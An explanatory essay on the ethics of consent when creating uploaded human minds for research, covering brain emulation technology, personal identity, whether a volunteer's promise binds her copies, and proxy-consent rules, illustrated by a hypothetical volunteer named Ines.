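# Consent and the creation of uploaded minds for research

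## What an upload is and what consent to research involves

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technique of scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. If the brain is a person's, the resulting mind is that person's upload. Nobody has made an upload yet, but one would start with the person's memories, skills and opinions, and would remember deciding to have the scan.

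Researchers could study an upload or use it as a worker. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons for pursuing emulation, including the hope of observing perception, memory and decision-making under controlled conditions, and of testing neurological and psychiatric treatments more quickly and cheaply than in living bodies. If the upload has experiences, those tests are done to somebody, and the obvious person to ask beforehand is the volunteer, the biological person who agrees to be scanned and copied. The project is the organisation that makes the upload, runs it and wants its work. People dispute whether the volunteer's agreement settles anything for the upload, and the answer depends partly on how emulation would work.

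### From a brain to a running model

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between an emulation and a good imitation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and views, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of biological detail, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

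Researchers would ideally start by recording the living brain's activity, because the wiring alone does not show how strongly or how fast each cell responds. To scan the wiring, technicians treat a dead brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To run the brain, modellers give each neuron and synapse a set of equations, fit the unknown values to whatever recordings exist, and connect the model to a real or virtual body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

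Each stage of uploading can lose part of the person. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that reconstruction software misses some synapses. Since synapses probably hold memories, these omissions could erase or distort some of the volunteer's memories. More computing time reduces the errors, with diminishing returns, and every later step involves the same tradeoff between accuracy and cost. Linssen and Koene expect different operators to make this tradeoff differently, so a volunteer who agrees to "an upload" has not specified how good a copy she will accept.

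The scan that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is destructive, and no existing method can map a person's brain synapse by synapse while keeping them alive. Magnetic resonance imaging works on living people but cannot distinguish individual neurons. Philosophers nonetheless discuss both destructive and non-destructive scans, because the two differ in who exists afterward. If a destructive scan produced a single upload, only the upload would remember signing the consent form, whereas after a non-destructive scan the surviving volunteer would remember it too. Branching occurs when two or more later people continue one earlier person in this way, and a project that runs several copies causes it with either kind of scan.

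Researchers could also do things to an upload that they cannot do to a human subject. A digital computer runs its model in small time steps, and between steps the model's entire state is a set of stored numbers. Writing those numbers to a file saves the upload, and loading the file on a second machine copies it. If the computer stops calculating the next step, the upload pauses and notices nothing. Loading an older file in place of the current one resets the upload to an earlier state and erases everything it has experienced since. Changing the numbers edits the mind, although editing it well would require knowing what the numbers do. The upload's speed depends on the hardware. At sixty times normal speed, it would experience five years in one month.

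Some enthusiasts present these possibilities as benefits to the uploaded person. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, describes a future upload as "editable" and able to run faster than real time. In a research project, however, the researchers would control these capabilities. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) treats the resulting vulnerability mainly as a problem of institutional design and less as one of individual conscience. He expects several competing institutions to protect emulated minds better than one central authority would.

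### Where the technology stands

Researchers have complete connectomes for a roundworm with 302 neurons and for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

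The closest anyone has come so far to modeling a human brain started from a non-destructive scan, and the result shows how little such a scan currently captures. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of normal speed. The essay, whose writer led the work on the 2025 report, still describes it as plausible that people reading it now will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within decades.

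Uploading came to wide public attention in March 2026, when Andregg announced that Eon Systems had made "a real uploaded animal", a fruit fly whose behaviour was 91% accurate. He did not explain how the company arrived at that figure. Two days later the company gave a much more guarded account in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had joined a published model of the fly's brain, built from simplified neurons, to a published model of its body. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust gathers on it, and feeds. The brain model influences the body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then produce the leg movements. The engineers describe the visual activity as somewhat "decorative", since it barely affects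 what the fly does, and say that learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. They do not claim to have shown that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

Outside specialists objected to the word "uploaded". The Carboncopies Foundation argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the walking and grooming come from routines in the body model and that the connectome acts as a switch for them. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so its objection does not come from hostility to the field. Before calling a fly uploaded, it would want evidence that the model's internal activity matches a living fly's and that the model carries the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual animal.

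Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a related point by experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They took the connectome of the roundworm, which has no legs, and fed it signals from a virtual fly's body through random connections. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor-neuron activity into forces on the fly's legs, and the fly walked realistically. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is faithful, although Brunton and colleagues did not test Eon's model, for which the company had released no code. One of the journal's reviewers wanted to see the same result with a shuffled or random network before accepting that the worm's wiring contributed nothing in particular. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded much of the criticism in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, telling The Transmitter that "this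 is not a full blown copy of a fly".

The limitation of Eon's fly that matters most for consent is that it cannot form long-term memories, because nothing in its brain model changes with experience. An upload with the same limitation could not learn a job, or compare today with last month and decide that it wanted to stop.

### Sentience as an assumption

What follows assumes that an upload is sentient, meaning that it has experiences and that some of them feel good or bad to it. This may be false. Most hopes for uploading rest on computationalism, the theory that mental states are computational states and that any suitable machine could have them. In *Everything and more*, Mandelbaum (2022) thinks optimism about emulation may be misplaced and gives reasons to favour a biological theory of consciousness. On such a theory, experience depends on the living tissue itself, or on something the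 tissue does besides passing signals in a certain pattern. Just as a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest food, a computer model of a brain might process every signal without feeling anything.

Talking to the upload would not settle whether it feels anything. A faithful emulation reproduces whatever causes a person to say "that hurts", so it would say this at the right moments whether or not it felt pain. Linssen and Koene write that a sufficiently detailed emulation would have sensations and a sense of identity, but they assume that emulation is feasible and set aside the debate about consciousness. This report assumes that uploads are sentient because the dispute about whose consent covers what happens to them arises only if they are. If uploads feel nothing, a project can still wrong the volunteer by misleading her, but it cannot wrong the upload.

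### The example of Ines

In a hypothetical case, Ines, a healthy adult, agrees to a non-destructive scan for a research project. The project will make ten uploads from the scan. Each will work for five subjective years, meaning five years as the upload experiences them, however long the computers take. The project may reset any of them. None will have contact with the outside world, and at the end the project will stop running them and store them. Ines reads these terms, asks her questions, signs, undergoes the scan and goes home.

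On day 40, one of the ten asks to stop.

### What consent to research requires

Research ethicists commonly divide informed consent into four elements. Disclosure means the researchers tell the person what they intend to do and why, what risks and burdens it may involve, and what alternatives she has. Understanding means she grasps what they have told her, which a signature does not prove. Capacity is the ability to weigh the information, decide and communicate the decision. Voluntariness means she decides without coercion, manipulation or pressure that she could not reasonably resist.

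Ines may well do better on these tests than many participants in ordinary trials. She is competent, nobody is pressing her, and she has read the terms. Disclosure is the weak point, because a project cannot describe from experience what five years as an upload are like until it has run an upload for that long, and the earliest attempts may go wrong. It is also unclear whose consent the four elements establish, since they describe Ines on the day she signed. The upload remembers that day as clearly as she does, but on day 40 it also knows what forty days of the work are like, and it can say for itself whether it consents.

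Consent in medicine and research is usually a permission. It allows an act that would otherwise wrong the person giving it, and she can normally take it back. Someone who has agreed to give blood may change her mind after the needle is in her arm, and the nurse must then take it out. Research participants likewise have a right to withdraw from a study. A promise, by contrast, creates a duty that the person who made it cannot cancel alone. If Ines promises to drive a friend to the airport, normally only the friend can release her from the promise.

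The agreement with the project contains elements of both permission and promise. When Ines lets technicians scan her head, she gives permission over her own body. The five years of work sounds more like a promise. The clause on resets is harder to classify, because it allows the project to erase part of a mind's experience, and Ines can permit that only if she has the right to give permission for that mind. If the upload that wants to stop is Ines, it could withdraw her permissions as she could, but any promise she made would still be its own. If the upload is someone else, it has given no permission and made no promise.

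### Whether the upload is the volunteer

Philosophers disagree about what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one. According to the psychological account, they are the same person if they are linked by psychological continuity, which is an overlapping chain of memory, intention and character. The chain doesn't have to be carried by any particular material, so Ines could in principle continue on a computer.

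On the biological account, a person is a living human organism and lasts as long as its life processes do. An upload doesn't continue those processes, so it is someone else, even if it remembers being Ines perfectly.

According to the no-branching account, psychological continuity preserves identity only while just one later person is continuous with the original. If two or more people are equally continuous with Ines, none of them is Ines, although any one of them would have been if the others did not exist.

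The condition against branching avoids a logical problem. If each of the ten uploads were identical with Ines, they would all be identical with one another, yet one of them wants to stop and the other nine may not. But the condition has an awkward result when the scan is non-destructive. Eleven people then have a claim to be Ines, including the woman who went home, and on a strict reading not even she is the person who signed. Many people would rather reject the account than accept that, and one common repair is to say that the continuer with the original body still counts as Ines.

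In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) doubts that any such criterion captures what people care about. He cares whether some future experience will be his, in the way his present headache is his, and he thinks nobody knows which facts decide that. An upload could have all his memories, sincerely claim to be him and be wrong. He still advises a dying patient to accept the offer, because the patient has nothing to lose. That reasoning does not apply to Ines, who is healthy and will stay alive whatever happens to the uploads. She has signed up either herself or ten other people for a total of fifty subjective years of isolated work, depending on whether the uploads are her.

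Opinion surveys show no consensus. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40.1% held that the traveller dies and 35.2% that she survives. Another 10.1% were undecided, and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter. The replica is made of flesh, so a philosopher could believe that the traveller survives and still deny that a person could survive on a computer.

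McKenzie and colleagues put the question about emulation to people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. They invited 46 people, and 22 answered between April and June 2025. Sixteen of the 22 (73%) at least leaned towards the view that an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience. Five leaned against it or rejected it, and one was unsure. Each respondent accounts for more than four percentage points, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than outsiders. The respondents were also imagining revival after preservation, where an upload might be all that is left of the person, whereas in Ines's case the original is alive and ten copies are at work.

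McKenzie and colleagues describe a split among supporters of emulation over the status of copies. Some hold that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is a death. Others locate identity mainly in memories and would sometimes allow a project to create and delete branches as long as the memories persist. A reset that erases forty days of memories without saving them would be unacceptable even under the second view.

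One respondent said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic, and that an emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to learn what it was. By the same reasoning, all ten uploads would start with whatever Ines believed about uploading when she signed. If they agreed with her on the first day, that would be evidence that the copying had worked, but not that she was right.

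## The view that the agreement binds the upload

When the upload asks to stop on day 40, the project can reply that the upload agreed to this and remembers signing. If Ines had made an ordinary promise to do a tedious job, coming to dislike the job would not release her from it. People who think the agreement binds the upload see no relevant difference between the two cases. Their argument has four steps.

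1. A promise binds the person who made it at later times, including times when she would rather not keep it.
2. Psychological continuity carries the duty forward. Anyone who has it with the person who promised owes what she owed, whether they run on neurons or on a computer.
3. Each upload has psychological continuity with Ines as she was at the moment of the scan.
4. So each upload owes the project what Ines promised.

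Hardly anyone rejects step 1, because a promise that lapsed whenever its maker changed her mind would be useless to the person relying on it. Step 3 is true if the emulation is good enough, though an upload that lacked some of Ines's memories might have only some of the continuity. Most of the disagreement is about step 2.

### How a promise could survive the scan

A thought experiment in *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) helps to defend step 2, although Chalmers uses it to discuss survival rather than promises. Each month, someone replaces 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, until nothing biological is left after 100 months. No month stands out as the one in which Dave stops existing, and Chalmers finds it very plausible that he survives throughout. Now suppose that Dave borrowed money from a friend the day before the first replacement. The friend would presumably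 still expect repayment in month 50 and in month 100. If she is right, Dave's debt does not depend on his keeping his biological neurons.

Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up from years to hours to seconds, and finally replacing the whole brain at once. He asks at what point a difference in principle could arise. He thinks a pessimist's best answer is that the intermediate stages matter. Arguably, a ship stays the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is a different ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

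Ines's case is harder because she survives the scan. Chalmers calls the two people who exist after such a scan BioDave and DigiDave, and grants that it is natural to see BioDave as Dave and DigiDave as a mere copy. He thinks an optimist should respond with an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a person's brain into separate bodies, with both halves still working. The original person cannot be identical with both of the resulting people, but Parfit suggested that she still stands in a special relation to each of them. He called this relation R, which is roughly psychological continuity, and suggested that it matters more than identity.

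If relation R is also what matters for promises, every branch inherits them. If no branch inherited them, someone who owed money could escape the debt by dividing in two. Both successors would remember borrowing the money and be able to repay it, yet neither would owe anything, and the lender could fairly object. She could also object to a closest-continuer theory, on which DigiDave continues Dave only if BioDave is gone, because an upload's debts would then depend on whether a body in another building was still alive.

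There may be a fact about identity that nobody has discovered yet. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares this possibility with the history of fatherhood. Before genetics, if a mother had had more than one partner, people could reasonably have thought that being the father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA's role revealed a further fact that many people and legal systems now care about. Kent can imagine a future discovery that ties a person to only one successor, even when several work identically. If that successor turned out to be the woman who went home, the ten uploads would be other people, and the project would be holding them to her promise.

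### What Ines expected when she signed

An upload can inherit only the promise Ines made, and the quality of her consent depends partly on what she thought would happen to her.

Suppose she expects to close her eyes in the scanner and wake as one of her eleven successors, with equal chance of being each. Ten of them are uploads, so she accepts a 10 in 11 chance (about 91%) of spending five years in isolated work, or about four and a half years on average. She therefore has every reason to read the clauses on resets and outside contact as terms for her own life. If she signs anyway, the upload that complains on day 40 remembers accepting the gamble, and its situation was the most likely outcome.

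If Ines instead expects to remain the original, she accepts no such risk. She may read the terms carefully and kindly, but as terms for other people. Her consent to the scan is as good as before, because her own head is being scanned, but her consent to the work is much weaker. Ten of the people who remember expecting to go home then find that they are not going, which suggests that Ines did not understand what she was signing in the way informed consent requires.

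Neither expectation is simply a factual mistake. All eleven people are certain to wake up, and the scan does not select among them at random. The figure of 10 in 11 describes the uncertainty each of them would have before opening their eyes and finding out whether the room is real. Someone who follows Parfit could say instead that Ines will survive as all eleven, and so has reason to care about the full fifty years.

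The odds also depend on how often the project runs the scan. They are even with one upload and about 99% with a hundred. If the project restarted each of the ten uploads once from the original scan, and each restart counted as another waking, the odds would rise to 20 in 21, or about 95%. A project that doesn't specify the number of uploads and restarts has not told the volunteer what she is risking.

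A mistaken expectation does not always cancel a promise. A man who offers to pay for dinner, sure that his friend will refuse, still has to pay if she accepts. So the project could argue that Ines's hope of going home does not cancel the agreement, unless its staff encouraged that hope to get her signature.

### Willing copies and binding oneself in advance

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of emulated workers, or ems, who routinely copy themselves. Ems often begin the working day by making a "spur", a copy that does a task, typically for about an hour, and then retires or ends. In his account, ems see a spur's ending as choosing not to remember part of themselves rather than as a death.

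An em that makes a spur knows that two people will remember the decision and that one of them will have to do the task. It also knows roughly what it is agreeing to, because it can watch older copies of itself in the same jobs. This is about the best case there could be for holding a copy to its original's decision. Ines has no older copies to watch, and five years is a much larger commitment than an hour. Hanson also expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, so even his willing workers could usually escape the work. Their willingness may partly reflect who gets copied. A critic of Hanson's at Econlib (2016) expects most ems to be copies of humble workaholics, whose attitudes would be poor evidence of an ordinary volunteer's.

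Perhaps Ines foresaw that an upload might want to stop and meant the agreement to hold anyway. People sometimes bind themselves in advance against a change of mind. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Some psychiatric patients sign instructions, sometimes called Ulysses contracts, asking doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time.

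These arrangements are easiest to defend when the later refusal comes from a passing loss of judgement and the person is likely to be grateful afterwards. Panic in the first hour after waking might qualify, and an agreement could reasonably include a day's wait before the upload decides. But an upload that makes a calm request on day 40 knows what the work is like, which Ines could only guess. Holding it to her decision would let her overrule it despite knowing less.

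### Durham's Copy

In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a volunteer prevents his own upload from shutting himself down. Paul Durham runs experiments on uploads of himself, called Copies in the novel. The first four ended their own lives within fifteen subjective minutes of becoming conscious. The fifth wakes in a virtual flat in 2045, panics, and decides to do the same. He opens the emergency menu, puts on the virtual parachute that represents the shutdown option, and pulls the lever, which comes off in his hand. Inside the pack is a note from the flesh-and-blood Durham, who explains that he has had the exit disabled because he needs the experiment to succeed this time.

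The Copy accepts much of the argument from continuity. He regards the decision to be scanned as his own, and admits that he made it freely, that nobody deceived him and that he knew the drawbacks. But he realises that he never took the drawbacks seriously, because throughout his preparations he had secretly comforted himself with the thought that he would "remain" outside. Durham is fictional, so his story is not evidence of how real uploads would feel, but it shows how someone honest, well informed and practised at making uploads could still fail to imagine being one.

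The timing of the note matters more for the argument. Durham had second thoughts on the night after the scan, and arranged to have the exit disabled while the Copy was on hold. The Copy's last memory is of lying on a trolley while technicians prepared him. He is psychologically continuous with the man on the trolley, who would not have gone ahead without a way out, but not with the man who removed it the next night. So even if the Copy inherited a commitment, it included the exit. Likewise, if Ines signed a second agreement a week after her scan, extending the work to ten years, it would not bind any uploads made from that scan.

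Durham's case differs from Ines's because he is both the volunteer and the researcher, so any promise he made was to himself. If the Copy continues Durham, he has as good a claim as the biological Durham to be the person who received the promise, and so can release himself from it. Philosophers dispute whether a duty is a duty at all if the person who owes it can cancel it at will. Ines's uploads cannot release themselves this way, because she made her promise to somebody else. The Copy eventually asks for new terms, under which he would work as a collaborator and equal partner but not as a guinea pig. Durham agrees at once, though he shows no interest in the Copy's doubts.

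### One signature and fifty years of work

Ines signed once, and the project expects fifty years of labour. An employer who hired one person for five years and then claimed fifty would be cheating, so critics may say that the continuity argument would justify an unfair demand.

How much work each upload owes depends on what Ines promised. Suppose she had borrowed $11,000 and then divided into eleven people. Her successors would owe $11,000 in total, or $1,000 each, and the lender could not demand the full sum from each of them. Likewise, if she had promised "five years of my work" and the project had then run ten uploads, they would owe five years in total, or six months each. But her terms specified ten uploads working for five years each. She knew the total, and none of her successors has to work longer than five years.

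This answers the objection and also limits the project's claim. If the project ran an eleventh upload from the same scan, that upload would owe it nothing, because Ines promised the work of only ten. The other nine also wouldn't have to finish the work of the one that wants to stop. Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a clan that shares liability, but Ines's uploads would share liability only if she had agreed to it.

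The reply assumes that each upload is a separate person who inherits a share of the promise. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. He also thinks the leading theories of personal identity rule this out, because they treat a mind as a particular concrete thing. If he is right, supporters of the binding view need a new account of how a promise works. It is far from clear whether one instance could fulfil a promise for all the others, as one diner can pay the bill for the whole table.

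### Uploads that have changed

People change, and uploads that spend years in isolation may change faster than most. Parfit (1973) held in *Later selves and moral principles* that psychological connections come in degrees and that past commitments bind less as the connections weaken. An upload that no longer shared Ines's interests or loyalties might have little reason to regard her promise as its own.

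Parfit later explored the problem with a case about a nineteenth-century Russian, retold in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016). The Russian, a young socialist who will inherit large estates, signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife's consent can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her to regard any later self who has lost his ideals as someone else. Years later he has lost them, and he tells her he releases her from the promise. She believes that nobody can release her, because the man she promised no longer exists.

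In the Russian's case, the person who received the promise has changed, whereas in the upload's case, the person who made it has. But if enough change can take away a man's power to release his wife from a promise, it could presumably also free an upload from Ines's promise. The objection is weak on day 40, when the upload has had little time to diverge from the woman who signed. It is stronger in the fifth year, although Ines would also change over five years at home and would still have to repay a five-year loan. Ordinary change doesn't cancel promises, so the objection works only if the upload has changed as much as the Russian did.

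The power to reset uploads creates a worse difficulty. If duty follows psychological continuity, a project could keep its workers fully bound by resetting them to the day of the scan every few months, before they had changed much. Erasing more of their experience would strengthen the project's claim. Supporters of the binding view could reply that nobody may strengthen a claim on another person by erasing her reasons for wanting release. That seems right, but it means that continuity alone cannot determine what an upload owes.

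### The original takes the reward

Suppose the project pays Ines $1.1 million. The woman who went home has the money, her friends and her freedom, while the uploads do the work. Durham's Copy resents this when he thinks of the other man living in his flat and spending his money.

Chalmers notes that it is natural to give BioDave, and not DigiDave, the rights to Dave's possessions and friends. He finds this unequal treatment uncomfortable if Parfit is right that Dave survives as both. It is particularly uncomfortable for a project that relies on continuity, because uploads close enough to Ines to inherit her duties should also be close enough to inherit her claim to be paid for them. Dividing the payment equally would give each of the eleven $100,000.

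In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a less generous arrangement, in which an uploaded contract lawyer considers letting someone pay to copy her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start with none of these and might owe the cost of its hardware. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. He compares her to a parent deciding whether to have a child. That comparison gives the project little support, since parents cannot sign employment contracts that their children must honour as adults.

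The project's better answer is that a promise can bind someone who gains nothing from it. People who borrow to pay for a relative's schooling or operation still owe the money, even though someone else benefits. Ines could likewise have chosen to let one successor enjoy the whole fee. That choice is believable if she expected a 10 in 11 chance of being one of the unpaid successors, but much less believable if she expected to go home with the money. Paying the uploads would not by itself make the arrangement fair. They would also need some chance to spend the money, but the terms cut them off from the outside world and end with the project putting them into storage.

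### What the upload owes

Some people would deny that the upload owes anything. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes a hypothetical well-regulated society in which copies "don't owe anything to their creators" and a server's owner must stop running anyone who asks. This proposal concerns legal rights, and a state could adopt it even if uploads did inherit promises, since the law does not enforce every promise that people ought to keep.

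If the argument from continuity succeeds, the upload can withdraw Ines's permissions, perhaps including the one for resets, but it still has a reason to keep her promise to work. If it stops on day 40, it owes the project something, perhaps an explanation, notice or help training a replacement. Ines would owe the same if she had promised to do the five years in person and walked out. The project could fairly complain that she had broken her word, but it could not lock her in the laboratory until she finished. It has no greater power over an upload that inherits her promise.

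## The view that the upload is a new person who agreed to nothing

On this view, the upload that asks to stop on day 40 is not breaking a promise, because Ines signed the agreement before the upload existed. The upload remembers signing only because the project copied her memory of it. Her right to let technicians scan her own head did not allow her to commit ten other people to fifty years of work.

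### Agreeing before one exists

An airline passenger depends on the pilots for her life, which seems acceptable partly because she chose to board. Chomanski contrasts such choices with the situation of an emulated mind, which may depend on its makers far more and for its whole existence. The mind cannot accept or reject being made before it is created.

Children don't agree to be born either, and few people conclude that having them is wrong. So the argument doesn't show that making an upload is always wrong, but it does show that the project needs a justification other than the upload's consent. Nobody can ask an upload in advance whether it wants to exist, but the project can ask whether it wants to work before giving it the first task, and has little excuse for not doing so. Ines's terms make no provision for asking.

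All this assumes that the upload is a new person rather than Ines. In her case, the biological and no-branching accounts both support this. But if a destructive scan had produced a single upload, the no-branching account would count it as Ines, and it would presumably be bound by her promises. Anyone who thinks that even a single upload is a new person needs an argument that doesn't rely on the no-branching account.

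Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, imagines two people reading the same book at the same pace, each so absorbed that neither thinks of anything else. While they read, their minds have the same contents, but there are still two readers. He concludes that a mind could think, feel and remember exactly as he does without being him. If so, the upload's memory of signing doesn't prove that it signed. But the example doesn't prove that the upload didn't sign, because the two readers had separate histories before they opened the book, whereas Ines and her upload share a single history up to the scan.

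Supporters of the view can defend it without settling the question of identity, by comparing the harm each mistake would do. If the uploads are Ines and the project lets them go, it loses some work, and it could have limited the loss by paying only for work already done. If they are other people and the project holds them to her agreement, it takes five years from each of ten people because of a promise somebody else made. A project that cannot tell which is true has good reason to treat the uploads as new people when it decides what they owe. The same caution would not justify denying them a share of Ines's fee, because wrongly giving them nothing would be the more serious mistake.

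### What a contract can do to someone who did not sign it

If Ines signed a contract saying that her sister would work for the project for five years, her sister would owe the project nothing, even if she were an identical twin who agreed with Ines about everything. The parties to a contract normally cannot impose duties on anyone else, and the exceptions usually depend on an earlier choice by the person bound. An agent can commit a client who has authorised her. Someone who buys a house may have to keep a promise the previous owner made to the neighbours, but he could have bought a different house. An upload authorised nobody and had no chance to decline.

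Supporters of the binding view worried that a debtor could escape her debts by dividing in two. She can't if the upload is a new person, because the lender can still collect from the original debtor or, if the scan killed her, from her estate, as lenders do when a borrower dies. The lender can't collect from the upload, just as it can't take the wages of a borrower's children.

Company law offers a closer parallel, because founders often sign contracts for a company before it legally exists. Their signatures alone do not commit the company. Once it exists, it can take on the contract or negotiate a new one, and until then the founders may be personally liable under the contract. By analogy, the project could put Ines's terms to each upload after it woke, and if an upload refused, the project could make a claim only against Ines. She might have to return part of her fee for promising work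 she had no right to promise. But the project wrote the terms and knew as much about uploads as she did, so it could hardly claim that she had misled it.

However, a contract can give rights to people who never signed it. A life insurance policy, for example, pays someone other than the person whose life it covers. If Ines had negotiated a wage for each upload, or a right to stop, the uploads could reasonably insist on that term while denying that they had any duty to work. These claims are consistent because the project did sign the contract, and the uploads would only be asking it to keep its promise.

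### One agreement and thousands of copies

If Ines's terms had allowed the project to run her scan "for research" without specifying the number of uploads, the project could have run ten thousand of them for five years each. Her one signature would then have led to fifty thousand subjective years of work.

A photograph of the model Lena Forsén shows how copies can be used in ways far removed from the agreement that produced the original. Forsén agreed to pose for a photographer, and engineers later adopted the picture, usually known as "Lena", as a standard test image for their software. The Pudding's *Can Data Die?* (2021) describes how it remained common in classrooms into this century. Around the release of a documentary about the picture in 2019, Forsén asked people to stop using it, saying, "It's time I retired from tech, too." By then, strangers had been copying it for decades, and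 nobody could have recalled every copy.

A picture has no wishes of its own, so Forsén's were the only ones to consider. Suppose Ines also came to regret agreeing and asked the project to delete all ten uploads. If they are new people, she has no more right to order that than to order them to work. She could reasonably ask the project to make no more uploads from her scan, but the project would have to ask the ones already running what they wanted for themselves.

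### Consent on the upload's behalf

In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Martine Rothblatt proposes that an ethics board or a guardian give proxy consent for a new digital mind, which cannot consent for itself. Parents do much the same when a newborn needs an experimental treatment. Rothblatt is a founder of the Terasem movement, which hopes to revive people from digital records. Under her proposal, whoever consents must have the new mind's best interests at heart and must not care mainly about the success of the experiment.

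Rothblatt discusses "mindclones", which software would build from a "mindfile" of someone's records and memories. Developers would first build reasoning, feeling and memory as separate modules. They would then ask the board for permission to connect a small part of each for a short time, as drug trials start with small doses. They would ask for more only if the first tests caused no pain or fear. If instruments showed a serious problem, staff would put the mind to sleep. Rothblatt accepts that some "tortured minds" may be created by accident, but does not think this makes the whole enterprise unethical.

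Waking an emulation gradually would be harder. A brain scan does not come in separate modules for reasoning, feeling and memory, so the first successful run of Ines's scan might wake a whole person. The project could keep the run short, but somebody would still wake up, perhaps expecting to see the scanning room.

A board that took the upload's interests seriously might agree to wake one that could expect a good life. It is hard to see how the board could accept the rest of Ines's terms, since the upload gains nothing from isolation or resets and the project could run it without either. Nobody knows more than Ines about what her uploads are likely to want, which is a reason to prefer her to a board as their proxy. But if the project is paying her, she also has a reason to say yes, and she won't have to live with the result.

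Chomanski doubts that boards would protect emulated minds, because there is little evidence that they protect today's research subjects. Some of the studies he cites are very critical of the boards' record, and according to others, nobody has workable criteria for judging how well boards perform.

In Terasem's experiment, people contribute to mindfiles, and the experimenters hypothesize that suitable software could draw a conscious mind out of them. The consent form asks each volunteer whether they agree to be revived as a digital consciousness, and whether they would also agree to move into a manufactured or regrown body later. These questions make sense if the volunteer is the person who will wake up, but if the mind that wakes is someone new, the volunteer has been choosing a body for a stranger. No mindfile has yet produced such a mind. In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*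 (2025), Ruben Novoa was still asking how far mindfiles and their software had progressed.

Rothblatt also argues that no proxy is needed, because a mindclone and its biological original are the same person, so the original's request is all the consent anyone needs. She compares the request to agreeing to plastic surgery, and says that any pain the mindclone felt would belong to "an existing soul". But Ines, at home, feels nothing when an upload suffers, unlike a surgical patient, who feels the results of her own decision. Even if Rothblatt is right, the project could not count on keeping Ines's permissions, because the upload would be Ines and could withdraw them.

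### Ines's uploads under the rules for children

American rules on research with children specify what a proxy may agree to. They cover studies that the US Department of Health and Human Services conducts or supports. Applying them to Ines's uploads is only an analogy, because the law would not regard an upload as a child and a privately funded project might never come under the rules. Even with a parent's permission, a study may go ahead only if a review board finds that it fits one of four categories.

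The easiest to satisfy covers research with no more than minimal risk, which means roughly the risks of everyday life or a routine check-up. Five years without outside contact far exceeds that, and so could even a single reset, which might erase months of someone's memories.

Riskier research can go ahead if it may directly benefit the individual child. The likely benefit must justify the risk, and the balance between them must be at least as favourable as the alternatives offer. The US National Institutes of Health's *May 2026 Tipsheet Children in Research and Component Analysis* (2026) says that boards should separately assess any procedure done solely for research, and ask whether that procedure might benefit the child. Starting an upload may benefit it, and the project might argue that existence is an enormous benefit to uploads that would otherwise have had no life. But resetting an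 upload for an experiment does not benefit it, and the project can start an upload without ever resetting it.

A board can also approve research that offers the child no benefit if it is likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. The risk must be no more than slightly above minimal, and the child's experiences in the study must be reasonably similar to those in the child's actual or expected life. A study of how uploads cope with being uploads might count as research into their condition, but most of the work a project wants from them would not. The project also could not defend isolation as a normal part of an upload's life, since the project itself causes the isolation.

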